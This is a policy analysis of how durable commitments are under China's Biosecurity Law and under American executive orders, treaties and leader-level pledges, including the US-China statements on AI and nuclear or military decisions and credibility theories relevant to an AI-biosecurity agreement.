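The Biosecurity Law binds Chinese ministries, companies and laboratories, but it does little to constrain the country's top leaders. The legislature can amend it within days at their request, and no court can enforce it against them. The law has changed very little since it took effect in 2021, but the leadership hasn't changed either, so that stability is weak evidence of what a new leader would do.

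### How the Standing Committee amends a law

A bill normally needs three readings, each at a separate session of the NPC Standing Committee. This usually takes six to fourteen months, according to NPC Observer, a website that follows China's legislature. If the parties concerned largely agree on the bill, two readings are enough, or one if the bill is also very narrow or changes only part of an existing law.

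Since March 2023 the Standing Committee has also been able to pass any bill after one reading in an "emergency situation", and it decides what counts as one. NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) warns that emergency lawmaking means no public comment and less scrutiny by lawmakers, even for an entirely new law.

The Standing Committee can also suspend part of a law without amending it. Since 2012 it has granted dozens of temporary authorisations for reforms that would otherwise have broken a statute. The 2023 changes removed a rule limiting these authorisations to certain regions, partly because three had applied to the whole military. A foreign government relying on an article of the Biosecurity Law would therefore have to watch for suspensions as well as amendments.

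The Standing Committee does not approve everything that the State Council, China's cabinet, proposes. In April 2015 the State Council proposed abolishing a licence for companies that inspect equipment such as boilers and elevators. Many lawmakers worried about safety, and the bill expired two years later without a vote. In April 2024 the State Council asked for permission to modify parts of the Food Safety Law in Hainan province, and the committee unexpectedly did not grant it. Changhao (2024, *April 2024*) could not tell whether lawmakers objected or only wanted more time.

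These cases show that a statute can slow the cabinet. They are weaker evidence that a statute can slow the Party's top leaders, because nothing suggests that either proposal mattered much to them. In its 2024 legislative plan, the Standing Committee describes its task as carrying out the decisions of the Party's central leadership.

### The April 2024 amendment

The Standing Committee has amended the Biosecurity Law once, on 26 April 2024. The amendment moved authority over human genetic resources from the science ministry to the National Health Commission, as part of a wider government reorganisation. The table shows the order of events.

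| Date | Step | Who took it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | A reform plan moves the centre that regulates human genetic resources to the National Health Commission | The Party's Central Committee and the State Council |
| 15 March 2024 | The government publishes a matching change to the regulation on these resources | State Council |
| 26 April 2024 | The Biosecurity Law changes, with immediate effect | NPC Standing Committee |
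| 1 May 2024 | The change to the regulation takes effect | State Council |

The Standing Committee seems to have passed the change after only one reading. According to Xinhua's *China's top legislature concludes standing committee session* (2024), it met from 23 to 26 April and approved the change at its closing meeting, in the same decision as amendments to two other laws. Neither Xinhua nor Changhao mentions an earlier reading, and a technical change to part of a law qualifies for the short procedure.

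A larger change would probably take longer. The latest revision of China's law on infectious diseases went through readings in October 2023, September 2024 and April 2025, according to China Daily.

The Party and the State Council decided on the transfer first, and the amendment to the statute came near the end of the process. 顾 and colleagues pointed out in March 2024 that the State Council had changed its regulation while the statute, which ranks above it, still named the old ministry, so they expected an amendment. The leadership obtained one five days before the new regulation took effect. This suggests that China's leaders want the law to support their decisions, although it did not make them reconsider the transfer.

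Other statutes took longer to update after the same reorganisation. The justice minister told lawmakers that six laws no longer matched the new structure, according to Changhao. The Standing Committee updated three of them in April 2024 and left the rest, including the law on China's central bank, for later revisions. China's leaders could therefore reorganise the government more than a year before the legislature updated all the laws describing it.

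### What Articles 4 and 10 give the Party

Article 4 of the Biosecurity Law puts the country's biosecurity work under Communist Party leadership. The first draft did not include this clause. The legislature's Constitution and Law Committee proposed it in April 2020, after Xi Jinping called for biosecurity to become part of the national security system.

Article 10 gives decisions on biosecurity to the "central leading body for national security", which is the Central National Security Commission, a Party body that Xi chairs. The Commission sets the national biosecurity strategy, guides how ministries carry it out, and sets up the committee that coordinates biosecurity work. Both articles remain in the amended text, the NPC Standing Committee's *Biosafety Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024).

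The law therefore places a Party body above the ministries and does not let the legislature or a court review that body's decisions. Gao Hucheng, who presented the first draft in October 2019, openly told the Standing Committee that the purpose of biosecurity legislation was to turn the Party's position into the will of the state.

The timing of the law also depended on the leadership. Members of the full NPC had asked for a biosecurity law for years, and 214 of them backed proposals for one in 2018 and 2019 alone. But *China's New Biosecurity Law Gives Limited Insight into Government Priorities* (Haynes, 2021) reports that the law was not a high priority in the Standing Committee's plan for 2018 to 2023. According to Haynes, it gained priority after a Chinese scientist created gene-edited babies in 2018, and COVID-19 then sped it up.

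Article 4 does not permit the Party to break the law. Under China's constitution, no organisation or individual is above the law, and the Party's charter requires it to act within the law. But only the Party can enforce those rules against its top leaders.

If Xi promised the United States in a matching declaration that Chinese companies would screen DNA orders, the Central National Security Commission could tell the ministries to start work without waiting for a new statute. It could also tell them to stop, and a foreign government might not find out.

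### Can anyone hold the state to the law?

Chinese courts can hold agencies to the law in some individual cases. A company can sue an agency for fining it or refusing it a permit, or for failing to act, but only if that failure affects the company's own rights. Courts cannot strike down statutes or hear cases about acts of state in defence and foreign affairs. A foreign government or arms control group therefore could not use a Chinese court to make Beijing enforce the ban on biological weapons. Executive Order 14292 has a similar weakness.

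Chinese prosecutors can sue agencies that neglect their duties and harm the public interest, but only on certain subjects. In June 2026 the legislature was considering a law to govern these lawsuits. The committee revising the draft said the choice of subjects should follow the decisions of the Party's central leadership. It is unclear whether the subjects will include biosecurity.

The legislature also has its own system, called "recording and review", for checking whether lower-level rules conflict with the constitution or statutes. In 2020, a review connected with China's new Civil Code found 2,850 documents that officials had to amend or repeal, according to NPC Observer.

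But recording and review covers only written rules, not what officials do. Citizens may only recommend a review. A few state institutions, including the State Council and the Supreme People's Court, can require one, but none of the five that originally had this power had used it by early 2023. The Central Military Commission's own legal office checks military rules in a separate process, so the commission's staff would be responsible for catching any conflict between its biosecurity rules for the armed forces and the law.

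Public complaints are another possible check. Article 8 gives everyone the right to report acts that endanger biosecurity and requires officials to deal with these reports promptly. Article 72 provides for disciplining officials who abuse their power or neglect their duties. Huang's *Assessing China's New Biosafety Law* suggests that Article 8 could protect whistleblowers like Li Wenliang, the Wuhan doctor whom police reprimanded for warning colleagues about COVID-19, but notes that the law gives no specific assurances. A scientist who reported a military laboratory would be taking a serious risk.

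### What the secrecy clause hides

Article 86 requires state secrets about biosecurity to be kept confidential but leaves their definition to the State Secrets Law, whose broad categories include defence, diplomacy, and science and technology. Officials therefore have a lot of discretion over what to classify.

Article 17 also limits what the public can learn. It leaves the release of major biosecurity information, such as the results of investigations into serious incidents, to the government bodies on the coordinating committee. It forbids anyone to fabricate or spread false biosecurity information, which is a reasonable rule against hoaxes but could also be applied to a researcher who contradicted the official account of an outbreak.

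A foreign partner could still read the statute, the ministries' published rules and their lists of dangerous items, and might see news of fines and prosecutions. It would have a much harder time learning how often officials inspect laboratories, what they find, or what rules the armed forces follow.

The secrecy clause is a bigger problem for a promise not to develop biological weapons with AI than for a promise to make companies screen DNA orders. The government would have to tell companies about a screening rule before they could follow it. Foreign customers would probably notice if suppliers stopped asking questions, but a military laboratory has no such customers.

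The United States also classifies some of its biodefence research, and federal law protects information about which laboratories hold listed pathogens. But members of Congress and inspectors general can examine classified programmes, and they sometimes publish what they find. In China, the bodies that could examine a secret programme all answer to the Communist Party.

### The American doubts about China's compliance

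The US State Department reported in 2019 that China was engaged in "biological activities with potential dual-use applications", which raised concerns about its compliance with the BWC, as Huang notes. The department repeated its concerns in later annual reports, including the 2024 report. It also said it lacked the information to determine whether China had eliminated an earlier weapons programme. China denies it ever had an offensive programme, says it has always complied with the treaty, and has asked the United States to explain its own biological laboratories.

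The American wording stops short of accusing China of a violation, and neither government can prove its case because the BWC has no inspectors. The Biosecurity Law took effect between the 2019 and 2024 reports but did not settle the American doubts. Those doubts are largely about military research, where the law gives outsiders almost nothing to check.

### Does the law work in practice?

Analysts disagree about the law partly because they compare it with different things. Its defenders compare it with the nearly one hundred separate biosafety laws and regulations that, by Huang's count, China had before. An official quoted in the National Health Commission's *Governments to cooperate to reduce biosecurity risks* (2020) said the older rules were inadequate or out of date and the new law would fill the gaps. The legal website China Justice Observer predicted the new law would become the fundamental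 law in its field.

The most detailed defence of the law is a March 2026 report by a China-based fellow at the Asia Centre for Health Security (Asia CHS). It credits the law with unifying fragmented rules on public health, biotechnology, genetic resources and laboratories. But it finds gaps where the responsibilities of different ministries meet, and says that practical capacity lags behind policy. These criticisms carry some weight because the author is sympathetic to the system. The report says it does not evaluate political decisions, so it does not address whether China's leaders would follow the law when they didn't want to.

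The critics judge the law against rules that a laboratory could follow without further guidance. Haynes thought in 2021 that the law looked more like a strategy document or a list of priorities. He noted that different bodies impose different penalties and that the text provides no centralised oversight of enforcement. Huang likewise compared the law to an American government strategy and called for verification and accountability measures.

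Both critiques date from the law's first year, when ministries had little time to add details. They proved wrong about human genetic resources, because ministries have since written detailed rules and enforce them. They still seem right about risky biotechnology research.

ChinaTalk's *How China's Preparing for the Next Pandemic* reaches much the same conclusion from later evidence. It finds that the three risk classes for research still lack concrete criteria. The law also often assigns duties to "relevant departments" without naming them, so it is hard to know which ministry is responsible. Much of the decision-making may therefore fall to review boards at universities and companies, which have an incentive to be lenient because their institutions compete with others.

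ChinaTalk also estimates that about 40% of the provisions in China's main laws on biological risks are clear enough for a local official or doctor to act on, up from 20–30% before recent reforms, but it reports little improvement in the Biosecurity Law itself. These are one person's impressions. It may be more telling that two major health laws that the Standing Committee passed in 2025 barely mention the Biosecurity Law, although it was supposed to be the general law for the whole field.

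Some Chinese scholars make similar criticisms. In *现代病原微生物技术发展中的生物安全法律规制问题研究*, 霍, 王 and 李 (2025) argue that China's legal framework lags behind technologies such as gene editing and synthetic biology, and that it is also behind on risk assessment and international cooperation. They recommend a way to adjust the rules more quickly as technology changes. Faster adjustment might improve safety but would make the rules less predictable for a foreign partner.

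### Why has the law been stable?

The law may have been stable because a statute constrains China's leaders. Changing one takes time, requires a public vote and may meet objections from lawmakers, so leaders leave it alone unless they have a good reason. The law may instead have been stable because the leadership has not changed. Xi called for the law, signed it in 2020 and signed the amendment in 2024, and there is no sign that he ever wanted to repeal it.

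The evidence since 2021 fits the second explanation better. The leadership is known to have wanted only one change to the law, and it got that change without visible resistance. The United States changed presidents in that period. Biden's AI order lasted less than 15 months, but it stayed in force until he left office. Comparing the two records therefore mostly compares a country that changed leaders with one that did not.

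Older Chinese laws provide some evidence for the first explanation. The infectious diseases law dates from 1989 and has stayed in force through two changes of top leader, from Jiang Zemin to Hu Jintao and from Hu to Xi, though the legislature has revised it several times. However, all three leaders came from the same party, and none had an obvious reason to want the law repealed.

The law's vagueness may also have helped it survive. Ministries can narrow a duty by rewriting their own rules, so the leadership seldom needs to amend the statute. The text could therefore stay the same for decades while the policy under it changed.

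Both explanations predict more years without an amendment, so the most useful evidence would be a case where the leadership clearly wanted to do something the law forbids. For example, a future leader might want to attract drug companies by lifting the ban in Article 56 on foreign organisations collecting human genetic samples. If ministries waited until the Standing Committee had openly amended or suspended the article, that would be evidence that the statute constrains leaders, especially if lawmakers delayed or weakened the change. If ministries let foreign companies start collecting samples first and the legislature changed the law afterwards or not at all, the statute would look much weaker.

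A new leader with different priorities would make such a case more likely. The Communist Party is due to hold its next congress in 2027, but if Xi stays in power, such a case may not arise for years.

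## Do promises backed by law last longer than those made by a president alone?

Promises backed by law probably do last longer on average. American treaties have outlasted executive agreements, and presidents are more likely to revoke an executive order if it came from the other party. But governments may choose the firmer legal form for promises they already mean to keep, so the form may explain only part of the difference. There are also exceptions. President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969 without a treaty or statute, and his successors kept the promise. Later presidents withdrew from two ratified arms control treaties without asking Congress.

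### Which executive orders do presidents revoke?

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, studied revocations of executive orders between 1937 and 2013. She used survival analysis, a statistical method for estimating how long something lasts and what shortens its life. She found support for her theory that an order's lifespan depends on both fixed features of the order and the changing political climate around it.

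Some of her results are fragile. In *Executive Action that Lasts*, Lowande and Poznansky corrected errors in the data, including 65 orders credited to the wrong revoking president. They then found that most of the effects could be positive, negative or insignificant depending on which other variables they included. The most robust result was that presidents tend to revoke orders signed by presidents they disagree with.

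Lowande and Poznansky studied nearly 6,500 orders issued up to January 2021. The average chance that a president revoked an order in the next presidential term was 11%. It was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher if the order was issued when one party held both the presidency and Congress. About three-quarters of the orders have never been revoked.

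These figures count formal revocations, which do not always change policy. In 1986 President Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once, about 23% of all the revocations in Thrower's data, and the White House said they were all obsolete or inactive. A president can also abandon a policy without revoking anything, and the figures would not include that.

The averages may also understate today's risk of revocation. Barack Obama revoked nine of George W. Bush's orders in 2009, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's when he took office in 2017. In January 2025, Trump revoked dozens of Biden's in a single document.

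Some presidential orders have results that are hard to undo, because they sell, move, destroy or reassign government property or staff. Lowande and Poznansky found that a president was about 6.6 percentage points less likely to revoke one of these in the next term, which is their most useful finding for biosecurity. One of their examples is Obama's 2015 order recalling grenade launchers and tracked armoured vehicles from local police. Trump revoked it in 2017, but the government had already scrapped much of the equipment, and the revocation made no practical difference to what the police had.

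By contrast, Biden's reporting duty for AI developers produced results only as long as officials kept collecting the reports. NSTM-6, the screening policy for DNA orders, also works only while officials keep enforcing it.

An order can also last because it creates supporters. *Persistent Unilateral Action* uses a formal model of how interest groups respond to presidents to argue that a president's action can start a feedback loop that gradually weakens opposition to a policy. DNA suppliers that have paid for certification under NSTM-6 might defend the policy against competitors that have not. They would have little time to organise, though, because the policy takes full effect in October 2027 and the next president takes office in January 2029.

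### Do treaties outlast executive agreements?

An American treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. An executive agreement is also binding under international law, but the president concludes it without that vote. Many executive agreements are "congressional-executive agreements", which ordinary majorities in both houses have authorised or approved. Others rest on the president's own powers.

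Nyarko (2019), in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, compared how long treaties and executive agreements last. He counted an agreement as ended when it dropped off *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's regular list of American international agreements. Treaties were less likely to drop off in any given year, even after he controlled for other influences such as which president was involved. Cambridge University Press's summary of the article concludes that if the United States stopped using treaties, it would lose a way of showing other countries how serious a promise is.

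The study provides limited evidence about a matching declaration. The main comparison in its summary is between treaties and congressional-executive agreements. Congress is involved in both, so the result does not directly test promises that a president makes alone.

The other limit is that an agreement can leave the list without anyone having broken a promise. Koremenos (2019), in a response to the article, points out that Nyarko uses how long an agreement lasts as a proxy for its durability. An agreement to run a joint research programme for five years, which both governments honoured and then let expire, would look less durable in the data than a treaty that stayed on the list for 40 years while one party ignored it.

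A matching declaration would not be on the list, because it is not binding. In *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2023), the law professors Curtis Bradley, Jack Goldsmith and Oona Hathaway gathered more than three thousand non-binding American agreements, including joint statements by leaders. They found that such agreements had become more common and included many of the most important American agreements of recent years. But the executive branch had not kept a central record of them, so it is hard to say how long a typical non-binding promise lasts.

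A December 2022 law requires the State Department to report significant non-binding agreements to Congress and publish them. It is unclear whether two separate national statements would count as an agreement under that law. If they did, members of Congress would receive the text and could ask a later administration whether it still applied, but the promise would still not be binding.

### Does the legal form make the promise last?

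Treaties might last longer because the form itself makes them harder to abandon. A government has to leave a treaty openly, and doing so may damage its reputation with other partners.

Treaties might also last longer because governments choose them for promises they already expect to keep. A president who doubts that a policy will survive has little reason to spend months persuading two-thirds of the Senate. The Senate also filters out controversial agreements, since a treaty needs support from both parties in almost any modern Senate. An agreement with that much support would probably have lasted longer in any form. Nyarko's controls cannot fully solve this selection problem because nobody can directly measure how much a government meant to keep its word.

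Some evidence suggests that selection is only part of the explanation. In *Treaties' End* (2008), Hathaway found that American officials often choose between a treaty and an executive agreement by following what earlier officials did on the same subject. Extradition agreements are usually treaties, for example, while trade agreements usually are not. If officials choose the form by habit, the choice is weaker evidence of how serious the government is. But it also means that treaties and executive agreements cover different subjects, some of which may be more stable than others.

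If legal form itself makes a promise last longer, the United States could strengthen a weak promise on AI and biological weapons by turning it into a treaty. If the form mainly reveals what the government already intended, China could learn something about American intentions from a treaty, but the treaty would do little to change them.

These figures all cover the United States, so they cannot show how long promises last under China's political system. Research on types of government does not fill this gap. Kurt Gaubatz's *Democratic States and Commitment in International Relations* (1996) found that alliances between democracies lasted longer than other alliances, but a promise between the United States and China would not be an alliance, and China is a one-party state.

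### What kept or ended earlier promises

The table compares six promises. They are well-known cases rather than a representative sample.

| Promise | Legal form | How long it lasted | What kept or ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | President's decision | Over 5 years alone; no president has reversed it | Little military value, destroyed stocks, then a treaty |
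| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Ratified treaty | 29 years 8 months | George W. Bush left to build missile defences |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Ratified treaty | 31 years 2 months | Trump left, citing Russian violations |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Political commitment | Under 3 years | Trump restored American sanctions |
| Obama-Xi pledge on commercial hacking, 2015 | Paired statements | Not formally withdrawn | US officials accused China of breaking it by 2018 |
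| Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons and AI, 2024 | Paired statements | No known withdrawal after two years | Probably each side's own interest |

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, limit its biological research to defence and dispose of its stocks. A memorandum to agencies put this into effect, and in February 1970 he extended it to toxins. Congress did not vote on either step, so the promise rested on presidential authority alone until the Biological Weapons Convention entered into force in March 1975.

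The United States gave up little by keeping the promise, because biological weapons were slow and unpredictable and it already had nuclear weapons. Officials also worried that an American programme would encourage poorer countries to develop a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The government destroyed its stocks between 1971 and 1973 and gave part of Fort Detrick, the main research site, to cancer researchers. A later president who wanted the weapons back would have had to rebuild the programme, the kind of obstacle Lowande and Poznansky describe.

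The promise also never had to survive a change of party without the treaty, which would have been its hardest political test. Gerald Ford, who succeeded Nixon in August 1974, was from the same party, and the treaty was in force before a Democrat took office. Not every official complied with Nixon's order. In 1975 a Senate investigation revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) still had about 11 grams of shellfish toxin that it should have destroyed.

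In the Iran nuclear deal of July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear programme and accept inspections in return for sanctions relief. The State Department called the deal a set of political commitments, not a treaty or an executive agreement. Congress had a chance to review it but never approved it. Four months before the deal, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". Tom Cotton, who now sponsors the Senate bill on DNA screening, organised the letter.

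Trump announced the American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018, even though international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's nuclear limits.

Party politics explains much of this, but the deal was also harder to keep than Nixon's promise, which his successors could keep by doing nothing. Many of the American sanctions were in statutes, and the president had to waive them every few months. Once a president stopped signing the waivers, the American side of the deal ended.

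In this respect a promise not to use AI to develop biological weapons would be more like Nixon's, and a promise that American suppliers will screen DNA orders would be more like the Iran deal.

The ABM Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against ballistic missiles. The INF Treaty banned both countries' land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each treaty lasted about ten times as long as the Iran deal.

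The ABM Treaty survived at least one serious attempt to loosen it. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new interpretation that would have allowed it to test missile defences in space. Senators objected that this was not the treaty they had approved, and Congress used its control of funding to keep the tests within the traditional interpretation.

George W. Bush and Trump, however, did not need a vote to leave. Each treaty allowed withdrawal with six months' notice, and the Constitution does not specify who may end a treaty. Courts have avoided deciding this. In 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by members of Congress to President Jimmy Carter's decision to end the defence treaty with Taiwan as part of recognising the government in Beijing. In 2002 a federal court dismissed a similar challenge over the ABM Treaty.

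American law therefore makes a treaty difficult to join and fairly easy to leave. Congress can protect a particular treaty by statute, as it did in December 2023 when it barred presidents from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. The ABM and INF treaties had no such protection.

Republicans both signed and left the two treaties, so a change of party doesn't explain these exits. The strategic situation had changed. By 2001 the Soviet Union no longer existed, and Bush wanted defences against countries such as North Korea. Trump's administration accused Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied, and also complained that the INF Treaty did not limit China. The two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under that treaty, but destroying weapons delays a reversal only if they are hard to replace, and the United States tested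 a new missile of a banned type within three weeks of leaving.

**The hacking pledge.** This case is the closest to a matching declaration. In September 2015 Obama and Xi each said that their governments would not steal trade secrets by hacking to help their own companies. Security researchers then saw fewer Chinese intrusions, although the decline had started before the pledge. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China was well outside the terms of the agreement. China denies stealing trade secrets this way. If Joyce was right, China broke the promise while the leader who made it was still in power.

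### The 2024 nuclear statement and its sequel in Shenzhen

The US presidency has changed party once since Biden and Xi made their statement in Lima in November 2024. According to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, the White House said the two leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need to develop military AI prudently. Formal nuclear arms talks between the two countries had stalled at the time, so the statement was not part of a larger negotiation.

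Trump does not appear to have withdrawn the statement after he returned to office. He had little reason to, since American policy already kept people in charge of nuclear decisions and Congress had put a similar principle into the annual defence act in December 2024. The statement's survival is therefore weak evidence that a presidential promise can last when a successor wants to break it.

Trump and Xi returned to the subject when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The main American account of their agreement comes from a television interview Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions from that interview. In one, "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, both sides agree that no "major military operation"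 should begin without a human involved.

If an automated air defence system shot down a drone by itself, that would break the first version of the promise but probably not the second. Bessent did not explain what counts as "major".

The Chinese account is different again. According to Rediff (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xi was describing what the countries should do about AI in general, not reporting an agreed rule for military decisions. Trump was vaguer still, saying that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

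| Account | What it covers | Role for humans |
|---|---|---|
| White House, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | "Human control" |
| Bessent, November 2026 | "Any military decisions", or the launch of a "major military operation" | Humans "involved" |
| Xinhua, November 2026 | AI in general | AI "under human control" |

Bessent's version covers much more than the 2024 statement but sets a weaker standard. A person who is "involved" might only watch a screen while the system decides, whereas "control" suggests that a person makes the decision or can stop it. In these accounts, neither Bessent nor Xinhua said that the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons still applied. News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that Bessent mentioned a "very robust discussion" about containing the growth of nuclear weapons, but as a separate subject.

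The two governments could have written something down, since Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen the same day. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that the White House and the Chinese and Russian foreign ministries each published it, and that the versions differed mainly in the order of the leaders and countries. Its four points cover reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, the legal immunity of state officials, and nuclear war. The Greek news site Newsbomb (2026), which published the full text in translation, noted that the declaration does not mention AI.

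It is unclear why AI was left out. Russia may have objected, since it had opposed similar language before 2024, or the three governments may not have tried to agree on a text. Either way, China could later say it never accepted Bessent's version, and the United States would have no joint document to cite. The 2024 statement is firmer in this respect, although Biden's successor did not negotiate it.

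The declaration also contains one of the longest-lived phrases in arms control, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Ozimek traces it to Reagan's 1984 State of the Union address and his 1985 joint statement with the Soviet Union. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France repeated it in January 2022, less than two months before Russia invaded Ukraine and put its nuclear forces on higher alert. The phrase has lasted four decades without a treaty behind it, partly because it does not require any government to do anything specific.

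China, Russia and the US agreed to little more in the rest of the Shenzhen declaration. City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration* reports that Xi urged them to implement what they had agreed. But the promised dialogue on nuclear risks has no timetable, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times.

### Trump's 2025 pledge on verifying the biological weapons ban

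In a speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 23 September 2025, Trump pledged to enforce the BWC and promised "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He also called on every country to help end the development of biological weapons.

The pledge reversed the position the United States took in 2001, when it rejected a verification protocol. Trump made the pledge without a vote in Congress, and a later president could withdraw it just as easily.

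Trump did not say what the system would do. The United States would not need anyone's permission to use AI to search scientific papers, trade records and satellite images for signs of a weapons programme. But a system that collected data inside laboratories would need the consent of other governments, including China's. It would also have to cover American laboratories and companies, whose secrets were one of Washington's concerns in 2001.

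Later steps have done little to make the pledge more concrete. Neither Trump's June 2026 order on advanced AI nor the White House's September accord with AI companies addresses whether governments comply with the Biological Weapons Convention. The Shenzhen declaration, which Trump signed with the leaders of two countries whose compliance the United States has questioned, does not mention biological weapons. It is unclear whether the administration has shown other parties to the convention a design for the system or asked Congress to fund it.

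Trump has not withdrawn the pledge, and he set no deadline for it. If officials stop working on it without formally revoking it, researchers who count revocations will miss it, and China could not point to a date when the United States broke its word. The treaty's next full review conference, due by 2027, would be an obvious place for the United States to present a proposal.

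## Have the reversals cost the United States credibility with China?

The reversals have probably done little damage to US credibility with China, judging by what Chinese officials and scholars have said in public. Beijing agreed to AI talks 16 months after Trump revoked Biden's AI order, and Chinese scholars commenting on the 2026 summits have worried about American politics in general. But China risks little by talking, so its willingness to talk does not show that it would believe an American promise on AI and biological weapons.

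### Why governments believe each other

Political scientists disagree about what makes a promise credible, and their theories have different implications for the American reversals.

James Fearon argued in 1994 that a leader who makes a public threat and then backs down faces "audience costs", such as losing votes. Other governments know this, so they take public threats more seriously. Later scholars applied the idea to promises. Under this theory, China has little reason to count the revocation of Biden's AI order against the United States, because the 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal that order and Trump would have faced audience costs for keeping it.

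Audience costs may also be low when an American president breaks an international promise. E-International Relations' *Wrecking Ball-In-Chief* cites polls in which 59% of Americans opposed leaving the Paris climate agreement and 63% opposed leaving the Iran nuclear deal. But most Republican voters supported the withdrawals, and the article predicted that voters would forgive a president from their own party even when they disagreed with him.

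Lisa Martin argued in 2000 that legislatures make a democracy's promises more credible. A legislature that takes part reveals any opposition early, and its support makes the government more likely to carry out the deal. On this view, China should have doubted from the start that rules resting on a president's signature would last. The revocations would have confirmed those doubts without adding much to them.

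Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that many autocracies, like democracies, can make credible threats because their leaders can be punished for backing down. This requires that other powerful people can remove the leader and that foreigners can see this. She expected most one-party states to meet these conditions, but not personal dictatorships. China is a one-party state, but its legislature abolished presidential term limits in 2018 and Xi has since begun a third term. It is now harder for foreigners to see who could punish him for breaking a promise, so under her theory China has less of an advantage in credibility than it might have had 20 years ago.

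Reputations may also belong to leaders rather than countries. McGillivray and Smith (2000), in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*, use a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two governments choose each round whether to cooperate or cheat. In their example, a government gets 4 points for cheating a cooperative partner, 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both cheat and 1 if it cooperates and its partner cheats. If one act of cheating ends cooperation for good, a government that cheats gains 1 point now and loses 1 in every later round. Cooperation then lasts only if each government values the next round at least half as much as the current one.

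McGillivray and Smith then change the punishment so that each government refuses to cooperate with a leader who has cheated it, but starts afresh with that leader's successor. This gives citizens a reason to remove a leader who cheats, as long as removal is not too difficult, so cheating puts the leader's job at risk. If holding office is worth 3 points a round to the leader, cooperation can last even when the leader values the next round only a quarter as much as the current one.

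They offer Jordan as an example of a fresh start. The Gulf states cut economic ties with Jordan after the 1991 Gulf War because it had refused to enforce sanctions on Iraq. When King Hussein died in 1999, the Gulf states quickly offered his son money and trade, although Jordan's policies had hardly changed.

If China blames the reversals on Trump rather than on the United States, his successor will start with a clean record in January 2029. But a promise Trump makes now would also lose much of its value when he leaves. Trump seemed to see the relationship as personal in Shenzhen in November 2026, when he told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

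Daryl Press is more sceptical about reputation of any kind. In a 2005 book on international crises, he found that leaders judged an opponent's threats by its power and interests at the time, and paid little attention to its past behaviour. If he is right, China will judge a particular American promise by whether the United States has the means and motive to keep it. A terrorist attack with a synthetic pathogen would harm Americans whoever was president, so China could expect Washington to keep wanting DNA orders screened. China would have less reason to expect lasting American limits on AI developers, because Washington also wants to stay ahead of China in AI.

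### Experiments on reputation and new leaders

In *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, Renshon, Dafoe and Huth (2018) tested whether a country's reputation survives a change of leader. In August 2014 they asked 1,804 Americans, recruited online, to read about a territorial dispute between "Country A" and "Country B" and estimate how likely A was to stand firm. They randomly varied four facts: whether A had stood firm or backed down in earlier disputes, whether the same leader had been in charge then, how much control the leader had over foreign policy, and which country was stronger.

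In February 2015 they repeated the experiment with a realistic confrontation between the United States and Iran, based on a war game. The table shows how much a record of standing firm, rather than backing down, raised the estimated chance that the country would stand firm.

| | Countries A and B | United States and Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of having stood firm before | 45 points | 34 points |
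| Additional effect if the same leader was still in charge, with little influence on foreign policy | 16 points | 5 points |
| Additional effect if the same leader was still in charge, with a lot of influence | 24 points | 11 points |

In the first experiment, the country's record still had an effect of 35 points after a new leader took over. Most of its reputation therefore survived the change, which contradicts the idea of a completely fresh start. *How Contextual Factors Influence Leader-Specific Reputations*, which reports another survey experiment, also finds that a state's reputation affects how people judge a new leader. The only other background factor that consistently mattered was the state's interest in the dispute, which partly supports Press.

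Renshon and colleagues conclude that reputations attach most to whoever has the most influence over a decision. A president can revoke an executive order alone, so by this reasoning China should blame the revocations mainly on Trump. If Congress repealed a statute, China should draw conclusions about the country as a whole.

The results also count against Press's argument, because past behaviour mattered whichever country was stronger. But a made-up dispute gives people little other information, so it may exaggerate how much past behaviour matters. The smaller effects in the Iran scenario are consistent with this.

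These experiments measured expectations about standing firm in a confrontation, not about keeping promises, and the participants were ordinary Americans. Studying the public rather than elites may matter less than it seems. *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* (Goldfien, Joseph and McManus 2022) reports that a comparison of 162 results from paired experiments found no statistically detectable difference between the two groups 88% of the time. Applying findings from American survey participants to Chinese officials is still a large inference.

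### Reversing a domestic rule and breaking a promise

When Trump ended the requirement that American AI developers report to the Commerce Department, he changed American policy without breaking a promise to another country. Biden had never promised China that the reporting would continue. Leaving the Iran nuclear deal was different, because China was one of the other parties.

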